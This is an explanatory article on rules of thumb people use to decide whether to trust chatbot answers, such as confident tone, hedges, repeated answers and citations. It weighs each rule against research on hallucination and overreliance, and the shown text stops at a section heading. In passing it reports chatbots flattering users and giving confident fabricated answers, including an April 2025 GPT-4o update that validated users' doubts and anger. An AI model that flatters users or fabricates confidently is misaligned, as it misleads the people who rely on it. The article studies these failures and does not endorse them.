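# Everyday rules of thumb for trusting AI chatbots, tested against the evidence

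## How chatbots answer, and how to test a rule of thumb

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Its wrong answers often look much like its right ones, and the person asking may have no easy way to work out the answer alone. So people use rules of thumb (researchers also say "trust heuristics"), which are quick habits for deciding whether to believe an answer without working it out themselves. Some users listen for a confident tone. Others ask the chatbot whether it is sure, or look for a link to a source.

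Such habits show up in records of real conversations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to sort 368,644 user replies to chatbot messages containing a checkable claim or recommendation. About 29% of the replies asked for support ("What is your source?", "Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. The rest showed no sign of checking, though users may have looked things up elsewhere.

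Each rule of thumb relies on a cue, such as a confident tone, a repeated answer or a citation. A cue's reliability depends partly on how chatbots produce their answers.

### From probabilities to sentences

A chatbot runs on a language model, a system that takes the text so far and gives every possible next piece of text a probability. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a toy model that continues the phrase "So long and thanks for" with one of four words, giving "all" a 44% chance, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The software draws one word at random in those proportions, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

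A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 59%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 95%. Developers could remove chance by always taking the most likely token, but the resulting text is generic and repetitive, so they usually leave some in. As a result, the same question can get different answers when asked twice.

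Developers train the model in three stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests with good responses. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of responses in which a rater, usually a person, has marked the better one.

### Why false answers read so well

Researchers call a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact a hallucination. Hallucinations start in pretraining, when the model practises only producing likely text, from examples that aren't labelled true or false. It can predict spelling and grammar, which follow patterns, much more easily than a stranger's birthday, which doesn't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday, a task at which any algorithm, however advanced,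 would make errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) formalized this idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Any model that generates text can also classify statements as valid or invalid, and they proved that its error rate when generating is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying. In a simplified setting, this means the share of facts a model hallucinates about is at least the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we would expect the model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays, even if every sentence in the training text was true. The capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

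That floor applies to a model fresh from pretraining. Later training removes many of the errors, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the rest to how developers score their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. For an earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

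The model has seen a vast number of examples of what a good answer looks like, but only one example of the particular fact, or none. Its answer can therefore read just as smoothly whether or not it has learned the fact.

### Why chatbots tend to agree

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user seems to believe or want. One source is preference alignment. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which responses raters would prefer, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This reinforces whatever raters like, which includes more than accuracy.

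For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of human preferences. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6%.

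Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how training can amplify a small bias toward agreeing with users. In their model, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If agreeing with a user's mistake earns more reward on average than correcting it, even light training makes agreement more common. To test how often this condition holds, they used questions in which the user leaned toward a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On the other prompts, stronger selection for reward pushed answers toward the truth.

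Newer evidence suggests that raters play a smaller part in making chatbots sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected responses in three datasets. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. The paper also traced sycophancy to automated graders told to favor qualities like supportiveness, and to user profiles that the chatbot receives along with the question.

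In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. This behavior also had mixed causes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

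Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which supplies facts that pretraining may have missed. Many also reason at length first. OpenAI, for instance, trains its GPT-5 reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought, a stretch of intermediate text, before they respond. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 still hallucinates, but significantly less, especially when reasoning. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues also covers models that search and reason, and for some questions, no search could find an answer.

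### The habits as arguments

Every rule of thumb here is a short argument, and all of them have the same form:

1. The cue appears with this answer.
2. The cue is commoner with right answers than with wrong ones.
3. The user can read the cue.
4. So the answer deserves more trust than it did before.

The argument fails if wrong answers show the cue as often as right ones, or if the cue is reliable but people misread it. The table gives the version of the argument for each habit.

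| Habit | Cue | The cue is commoner with right answers if... | The user has to... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking only the answers that look wrong | The answer looks plausible | errors tend to look odd | notice oddness in an unfamiliar subject |
| Judging by tone | Confident, fluent or friendly wording | wording gets more hesitant as answers get shakier | separate real hesitation from style |
| Asking how sure it is | High stated confidence | stated confidence rises with accuracy (calibration) | turn a number or phrase into a decision |
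| Asking for the reasoning | A convincing explanation | wrong answers come with worse explanations | find the flaw |
| Asking "Are you sure?" | The chatbot stands by its answer | wrong answers change more often than right ones | tell a correction from a concession |
| Asking again, or asking another chatbot | The same answer comes back | errors differ from one attempt to the next | see whether two answers really match |
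| Trusting agreement | The answer fits the user's own view | the chatbot would have disagreed with a mistaken user | know how far the question gave the view away |
| Judging by track record | Right answers on familiar subjects | accuracy carries over to unfamiliar ones | grade the earlier answers fairly |
| Looking for sources | A citation or link | the source exists and supports the claim | open it and read it |

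### What a cue is worth

One number sums up the strength of a cue. The likelihood ratio is how often the cue appears with right answers divided by how often it appears with wrong ones. At 1 the cue tells you nothing. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to use it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds equal the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The prior odds are the odds before the user sees the cue, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

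Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, so the prior odds of a right answer are 4 to 1. Suppose also that it sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.12, and the posterior odds are about 4.5 to 1. A confident tone therefore raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to about 82%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 answers, 760 right ones and 170 wrong ones sound confident, and 760 out of 930 is about 82%.

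Now suppose the user has a check that 90% of right answers pass but only 10% of wrong ones do. The ratio is 9, so the odds that the answer is right go from 4:1 to 36:1, and the chance rises to about 97%. Both cues turn up with at least 90% of right answers. They differ in how often they turn up with wrong ones, which a user seldom gets to see.

Even if a cue is only a weak reason to believe an answer, its absence can be a fairly good reason to doubt one. In the same example, only 5% of right answers lack the confident tone, compared with 15% of wrong ones, so a hesitant answer has about a 57% chance of being right.

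Misreading weakens even a strong cue. If a user misreads passes as fails, and fails as passes, 30% of the time, then 66% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones will seem to pass the check. The ratio drops from 9 to about 1.9, and a seeming pass raises the chance that the answer is right to 89% instead of 97%. A user also cannot multiply the ratios of several cues unless the cues are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. If the same factor makes an answer sound sure and its explanation sound good, counting both cues overstates the evidence.

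### Accepting more answers, or telling right from wrong

Trust is an attitude towards a chatbot, while reliance is acting on its answer or adopting it. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still rely on it, for example by pasting its answer into a report to meet a deadline. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. To avoid both, a person needs discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and has to act on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term "appropriate reliance" only for that combination.

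*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that research on advice has typically measured reliance by whether people take the advice. This is simpler than measuring whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. A habit can lead people to take more advice without improving that ability, and the results will still look good if the chatbot is usually right.

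Suppose one user accepts every answer a chatbot gives, while another accepts 90% of right answers and only 30% of wrong ones. The second user is clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But if the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the first user judges 95% of answers correctly and the second only 89%, because she rejects more right answers than wrong ones. If half of the answers are wrong, the first user judges 50% correctly and the second 80%.

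In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) designed their experiment around this problem. Each participant judged AI answers to eight hard science and mathematics questions, and the researchers made sure that four of the answers were wrong. People who saw the answers without explanations accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. This weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would have been hard to see with a nearly perfect AI. But a test with half the answers wrong is unrealistic, so it cannot show how often people would go wrong in ordinary use.

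Accepting nearly everything a chatbot says can also be reasonable. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who first forms an answer and then decides whether to switch to the AI's. When the AI is more accurate than the person, switching freely can improve results even if the person is bad at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, because the gains outweigh the occasional error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* classes such behaviour as mere compliance. It gives good results on average but does not protect the person when the chatbot is wrong, which is when a rule of thumb is supposed to help.

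### What tests on older models can show

Error rates do not carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, but o4-mini got 75% wrong and the newer model 26%. The difference arose because the newer model declined to give a specific answer to 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini. When they did give a specific answer, o4-mini was right about one time in four and the newer model close to one time in two.

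A test from 2023 cannot show how often a chatbot errs in late 2026, and a cue's likelihood ratio can also go out of date. An older test is still useful for showing how a cue works. If models learn fluent wording from patterns unrelated to whether a given fact is right, fluency should stay a weak cue for as long as developers train them that way. If a newer model has learned to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, its willingness to answer becomes a better cue than before, and only a test on that model can show how much better.

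## Checking only the answers that look wrong

Most people who use chatbots check only some answers. They usually say they check when an answer seems off or when a mistake would matter. The first approach works only if wrong answers tend to look wrong to the person reading them. The second doesn't depend on how the answer looks, but the user has to know how serious a mistake would be.

### What people say they do

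*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 39 said they never verified answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 checked some of the time. The most common checks were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had said about the topic online. People were least likely to ask the chatbot how confident it was or to compare several chatbots.

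About 39% of respondents gave high stakes as a reason for checking, while 58.5% wanted to be sure of the facts for their own use and 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing the information on. Respondents also rated the statement that they check only if something seems obviously false, and their average rating was close to the middle of the scale.

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) collected written answers from 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. One person wrote that when answers seem strange, "I follow my gut instinct". A quarter said they decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error. Another participant was more likely to check when a mistake would do more harm, when they knew less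 about the subject, and when the answer seemed less logical.

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. About 67% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it. In the same survey, 68% said they always verify facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas.

The share of people who say they always check ranges from 1.4% in the US survey to 38% in the German-speaking one. Part of the gap probably arises because Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven specific steps, while Ryser and colleagues asked about verification in general. A few of Ryser's participants also contradicted themselves, saying they verified everything and then that they relied on the chatbot's summaries without question. The surveys are better evidence of which policies people approve of than of how often they follow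 them.

Users also tend to think they can spot errors. In the US survey, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy, and 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. In the German-speaking survey, more than half of the participants who had come across hallucinations said they had recognized them by the poor quality of the content. But people can only report the errors they noticed, so these surveys don't show how many errors they missed or what those errors looked like.

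Ryser and colleagues recommend using intuition to detect hallucinations, especially when a proper check isn't feasible, but warn that it can create false confidence. Someone who checks only odd-looking answers will miss plausible errors unless those cause trouble later, so each error they catch will seem to confirm that errors look odd. This makes experience a poor guide to whether the habit works.

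### What conversation records show

Biswas and Lin studied records of conversations, which don't depend on memory. Most user replies showed no sign of checking, and requests for support and objections were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned or disputed the answer in about 70% or more of those replies. This group included about 14% of technical help conversations, 12% of those in which users sought information and 5% of those about writing.

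Features of an answer, such as links, hedges and disclaimers, were weak predictors of how the user would reply. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from these features scored 0.55. Predictions from the topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation scored 0.59, which is still weak.

These records don't show whether a user clicked a link or searched elsewhere, so someone who looked the answer up, found it was right and moved on counts as accepting it. The analysis also leaves out answers the user didn't reply to, and many quick factual questions may end that way. Most importantly, nobody marked which answers were wrong, so the data can't show whether those were the ones users questioned.

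In its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, studied a different cue, whether the work looks finished. It used its own models to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. About 12% of them produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in other conversations. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

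These figures are differences between two groups of conversations, not the share of users who checked. A drop of 3.7 points could be a large fall, from 10% to 6.3%, or a small one, from 50% to 46.3%.

Users may have questioned the work less because it looked polished, but Anthropic gives two other possible explanations. Factual precision may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface. Users may also have tested the result outside the conversation, for instance by running the code. The study can't separate these explanations.

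### Do people check the answers that are wrong?

Testing whether wrong answers make people suspicious requires knowing which answers are wrong and seeing who checks them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

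The wrong answers were plausible. For example, the chatbot named the Anopheles mosquito as the single man-eating animal responsible for the most deaths. Mosquitoes do kill very large numbers of people, but by spreading disease. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, which killed people in Nepal and India.

People were not detectably more or less likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, whether by opening ordinary websites, consulting other AI tools or asking the chatbot a further question. The estimates are imprecise, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. For ordinary websites, the odds of checking a right answer could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.7 times the odds of checking a wrong one.

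Whether people checked an answer depended far more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary website for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened any, and only 54 opened them for some questions and not others. Yet 115 said afterwards that they checked under certain conditions, and most participants mentioned intuition, such as an answer sounding wrong. Some of the 115 may instead have been selective about when they used other AI tools. Still, many people who believe they pick out doubtful answers seem to check nearly everything or nearly nothing.

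When people doubted the chatbot, they accepted fewer of its answers, but the doubt didn't help them much in telling right answers from wrong ones. After each question, participants rated how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. In the researchers' statistical model, a rating one standard deviation higher went with about 85% lower odds of accepting a wrong answer and about 79% lower odds of accepting a right one. Across all the questions, people who thought a question was harder for the chatbot did slightly worse.

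The evidence is mixed on whether trust in chatbots predicts checking. Yazan and colleagues found that people with more trust in chatbots were much less likely to open other sources. But they measured trust after the task, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found errors. Pyae found no detectable link between trust and double-checking (correlation 0.01), but that survey measured each with a single self-report question, so it could easily have missed a weak link. A warmer chatbot style did not detectably change how often people checked, although people accepted more of the warm chatbot's wrong answers.

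Participants who opened more websites were no more accurate. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues take this as a sign that AI tools can help with verification. I think this is weak evidence, because participants did no better on the questions where they consulted more AI tools than they usually did. People who use several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task. The questions were also hard to answer by searching the web, because the researchers chose ones where online sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results.

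The experiment may understate how well suspicion works in ordinary use. GPT-4.1 generated the chatbot's wrong answers, but the researchers edited them to have a similar structure to the right ones. Some everyday errors are much easier to see, such as an answer that contradicts itself. Participants also had to agree to install the tracking extension, and most people who started the survey dropped out at that point.

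Other experiments also suggest that people notice little difference between right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer each. On average, people rated the accuracy of wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 and right answers 3.78. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw no explanations accepted right answers only about 1.1 times as often as wrong ones. With that likelihood ratio, "it looks acceptable to me" is about as weak a cue as the confident tone in the earlier example.

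### How an answer changes what people think they know

Another weakness of relying on suspicion is that a ready answer can remove the feeling of not knowing, which is often what makes people look something up. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to advice from an AI model.

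The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's advice would nearly always be wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat that used wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared automatically.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the experiments without money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with AI. The advice must therefore have led some people away from answers they would have got right alone. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

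The researchers then paid people 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and did neither when people declined to answer. Answering earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the first experiment with these payments, people with AI got 17% of the questions right and declined 2%, which means an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions. People without AI got 33% right and declined 21%, for an average loss of about 8 cents.

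Money made people more careful. In that experiment, they asked the AI for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and the share of right answers among people with AI rose from 10% to 17%. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, people with AI also declined more often, 8% of the time instead of 2%. But we can't tell whether higher stakes made people better at recognizing bad advice. Nearly all of the advice was bad, so ignoring it more often, even at random, would have improved the results.

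Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. I don't think this follows, because the participants didn't know the advice was wrong. If the AI tools they had used before were usually right, following this one could have been a reasonable bet. The experiments show that the wrong answers didn't make people wary, but not how often chatbots mislead people in practice. The researchers note that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as much when the advice is usually right. When they tried the questions on stronger models, including GPT-5.5, the models often answered correctly on all but the hardest one.

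### Choosing by stakes instead

Nobody can check everything a chatbot says. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Someone who verified every one would lose most of the time the chatbot saved. So users need some way to choose which claims to check, and a policy that misses errors may still be the best one available.

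A simple model helps to compare the options. Suppose that a check always reveals an error. Then checking is worthwhile when

chance that the answer is wrong × harm if it is wrong > cost of checking

People who check only the answers that look wrong are judging how likely an error is from the answer's appearance, and the evidence above suggests that they do this badly. They could instead choose what to check by how much harm an error would do. They often have a better basis for judging harm, because it depends on their own plans, such as whether they are about to take a medicine, sign a contract or settle a bet. Respondents in the Warren and colleagues survey at least ranked subjects in a sensible order when they rated how important it would be to know that a chatbot was unsure. 79% considered it important for health advice and 77% for legal matters, but only 42% for role-playing and games.

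Suppose a user gets 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. A mistake would cost $100 on 20 of the questions and $1 on the other 80. If errors are equally common in both groups, two of the wrong answers cost $100 each and eight cost $1 each, so a user who checks nothing loses $208.

Suppose the user is fairly good at sensing errors, and doubts 40% of the wrong answers but only 20% of the right ones. Checking every doubtful answer takes 22 checks and finds four errors on average. The other six remain, with an expected loss of about $125. If she instead checks the 20 questions where an error would be expensive, she finds only two errors on average, but her expected loss falls to $8.

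This result depends on the stakes being very unequal. If every mistake did the same harm, checking the answers that look wrong would work better in this example, because 22 checks would find four errors, compared with about two if the answers were picked at random. Choosing by stakes also fails when the user misjudges the harm. A wrong date in a rough draft may not matter today, but it will matter if the draft becomes a report that other people rely on. It makes sense to judge the stakes again before sharing or acting on an answer.

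Users can also estimate the chance of an error from the question instead of the answer. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues implies that models without access to other sources are more likely to be wrong about facts that rarely appear in their training text. Users can often tell that a question is obscure even when they cannot tell whether the answer is right. The case for checking is clearest when the question is obscure and the stakes are high.

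An answer that contradicts itself or conflicts with something the user knows well is still worth checking, even if little depends on it. But when a mistake would be serious, an answer's plausibility is not a good reason to skip the check.

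## Judging by tone: confident, fluent and friendly answers

Users notice an answer's tone even if they never check the answer. Tone includes how assertive, fluent, long and warm the answer is, and users don't have to ask for it. A figure such as "80% confident", which a chatbot gives on request, is a different cue.

### Why confidence means more from a person

Among people, a confident tone is a fair sign of knowledge because bluffing can damage a person's reputation. A colleague who says "definitely" and turns out to be wrong looks foolish, and after a few such mistakes people stop believing her, so she has a reason to save the word for things she knows.

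Developers can lose customers over a chatbot's wrong answers, and they could train it to hedge when it is likely to be wrong. But the usual training and tests also reward fluent guesses, so a chatbot can sound as sure of a fact it never learned as of one it did.

Researchers can change a chatbot's tone without changing its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) told models to mention that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote all three versions for the same correct answer to a physics question. In an unsure version, it gave a made-up reason for doubt, that two carts might be moving in different directions even though they had stuck together.

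Nobody tells a chatbot how sure to sound in ordinary use, so its hedges could still track its errors.

### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly downloadable models on 142 factual questions, grading both the answers and their wording, without asking the models to express doubt. Hedges such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones.

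The table applies these rates to a chatbot that is right 80% of the time.

| Wording | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 88.9% | 75.3% | 1.18 | 83% |
| Hedge | 11.1% | 24.7% | 0.45 | 64% |

A hedge is a real warning that an answer may be wrong, but the lack of one is hardly reassuring, because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The share was 61% for Gemma 4 31B and 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

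The researchers also asked each question with a key detail missing. One question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models declined to answer or asked for the missing detail about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. Their wrong answers included a hedge 27% of the time for incomplete questions and 22% for complete ones, a difference that could be chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

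Hedging was a weaker sign of a wrong answer when questions were incomplete, because the models also hedged more of their right answers. Hedges were about 2.7 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones when questions were complete, but only about 1.7 times as common when they were incomplete.

These rates may not hold for the leading commercial chatbots, since Sadi and colleagues tested none of them. They also told the models to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. They put milder words such as "likely" in a middle category with plain statements, rather than counting them as hedges. But even with all three categories, from hedged to assertive, wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

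### Length and warmth

The length of an answer may depend on who is asking, even though a long answer can seem to reflect more knowledge. When Sadi and colleagues asked 50 harmless medical questions, the answers averaged 188 words if the user gave no identity and 259 to 268 words if the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. The researchers did not grade the answers' quality, so the extra words may have been useful to some readers.

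Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that longer answers were slightly more accurate. The error rate was about 0.3 percentage points lower for each extra 100 characters.

The researchers mainly studied warmth. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each one with its original version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

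The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The average increase ranged from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, with an overall estimate of 7.4. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than the average for any of the tests.) The gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

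Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

This experiment compares models rather than individual answers. If a chatbot is always equally warm, its warmth can't help a user tell which of its answers are wrong. At most, warmth is a reason to trust all of its answers less, especially when the user is upset or has stated an opinion. Even that may not hold for today's chatbots, because the tested models date from 2024 and developers may have since found ways to add warmth without losing accuracy.

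### How people read tone

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge an answer from the way a chatbot explains it. Participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When the researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one, people had given the right one the higher estimate 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that was missing from their explanations.

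In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, but the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference that could be due to chance.

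Explicit doubt strongly affected whether people relied on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". They were less consistent about phrases in between, relying on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, although the two mean nearly the same thing. Part of that gap may be noise, because all the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase.

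People largely agree on how certain an answer sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), an individual annotator labelling the certainty of chatbot answers matched the agreed label 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. The researchers picked the annotators for their accuracy, so ordinary readers may agree less often.

A confident tone can also make people less critical. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a pictured situation and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Compared with a neutral tone, words like "definitely" and "obvious" lowered the odds of people reporting an error by about 39%. People did not agree with the judgment more or report more trust in the system. The estimate covers both sound and flawed explanations,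 so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms.

A conversational style can also make people trust a chatbot more. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a health assistant a question, and the assistant gave them false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 2026). People trusted the assistant more when its style was more conversational, which made them less likely to think of it as a mere machine. Yazan and colleagues also found that people accepted more wrong answers from a warmer chatbot.

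Everyone in Liao and Sundar's experiment received false information, so the experiment shows that style can persuade people, but not whether style changes how well they tell true claims from false ones.

### When a hedge helps

People react to hedges, but they don't necessarily end up with better answers. In an experiment from *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. For some participants, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the AI's answers, so a hedge was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

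People who saw hedges like "I'm not sure, but..." agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. This is surprising, because the hedges were equally common in right and wrong answers (a likelihood ratio of 1). Rejecting more answers at random would not have improved accuracy, because half of the rejected answers would have been right. The hedges must have improved people's judgment in some other way. Participants could use any source they liked, so they may have looked more things up or thought harder. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

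Steyvers and colleagues found less benefit when people had little other information to rely on. When they looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. People often had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

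Liao and Sundar also tested whether a chance to verify the information would counteract the conversational style. Some participants saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence, and others could choose whether to click it. McVerry reports that the icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those with a choice clicked. People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, but this result, like those of the other experiments, suggests that a warning is most useful when it leads to a check.

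Which answers carry the warning also matters. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces from someone else's instructions. People who saw only the AI's usual messages, and not the board, said they would accept 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to messages about moves they knew were wrong. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of right ones.

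A real chatbot has to place hedges without an answer key. When the researchers placed them according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, the hedges could do more harm than good. Participants also judged recordings, so their choices show what they would intend to do rather than how they would act in a live task.

### The disclaimer on every answer

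Many chatbots add a disclaimer to medical answers, such as advice to consult a doctor. If the disclaimer appears on every answer, it doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. When 80% of a chatbot's answers are right, an answer with the disclaimer still has an 80% chance of being right.

Sadi and colleagues asked 50 safety questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, and found a caveat in 90.8% of the answers to users who gave no identity and 99.2% of the answers to users who claimed to be patients with a new prescription. The study did not grade the answers, but caveats this common can do little to help users spot the wrong ones. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are right and 908 carry a caveat. Even if all 200 wrong answers have one, so do 708 right ones, and an answer with a caveat still has a 78% chance of being right, compared with 80% for all answers.

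A disclaimer can still be good advice, because it reminds the user that a mistake about medicine could be serious, which is a reason to check the answer whatever its tone. But it doesn't help the user decide which of two medical answers to doubt.

### A specific "I don't know"

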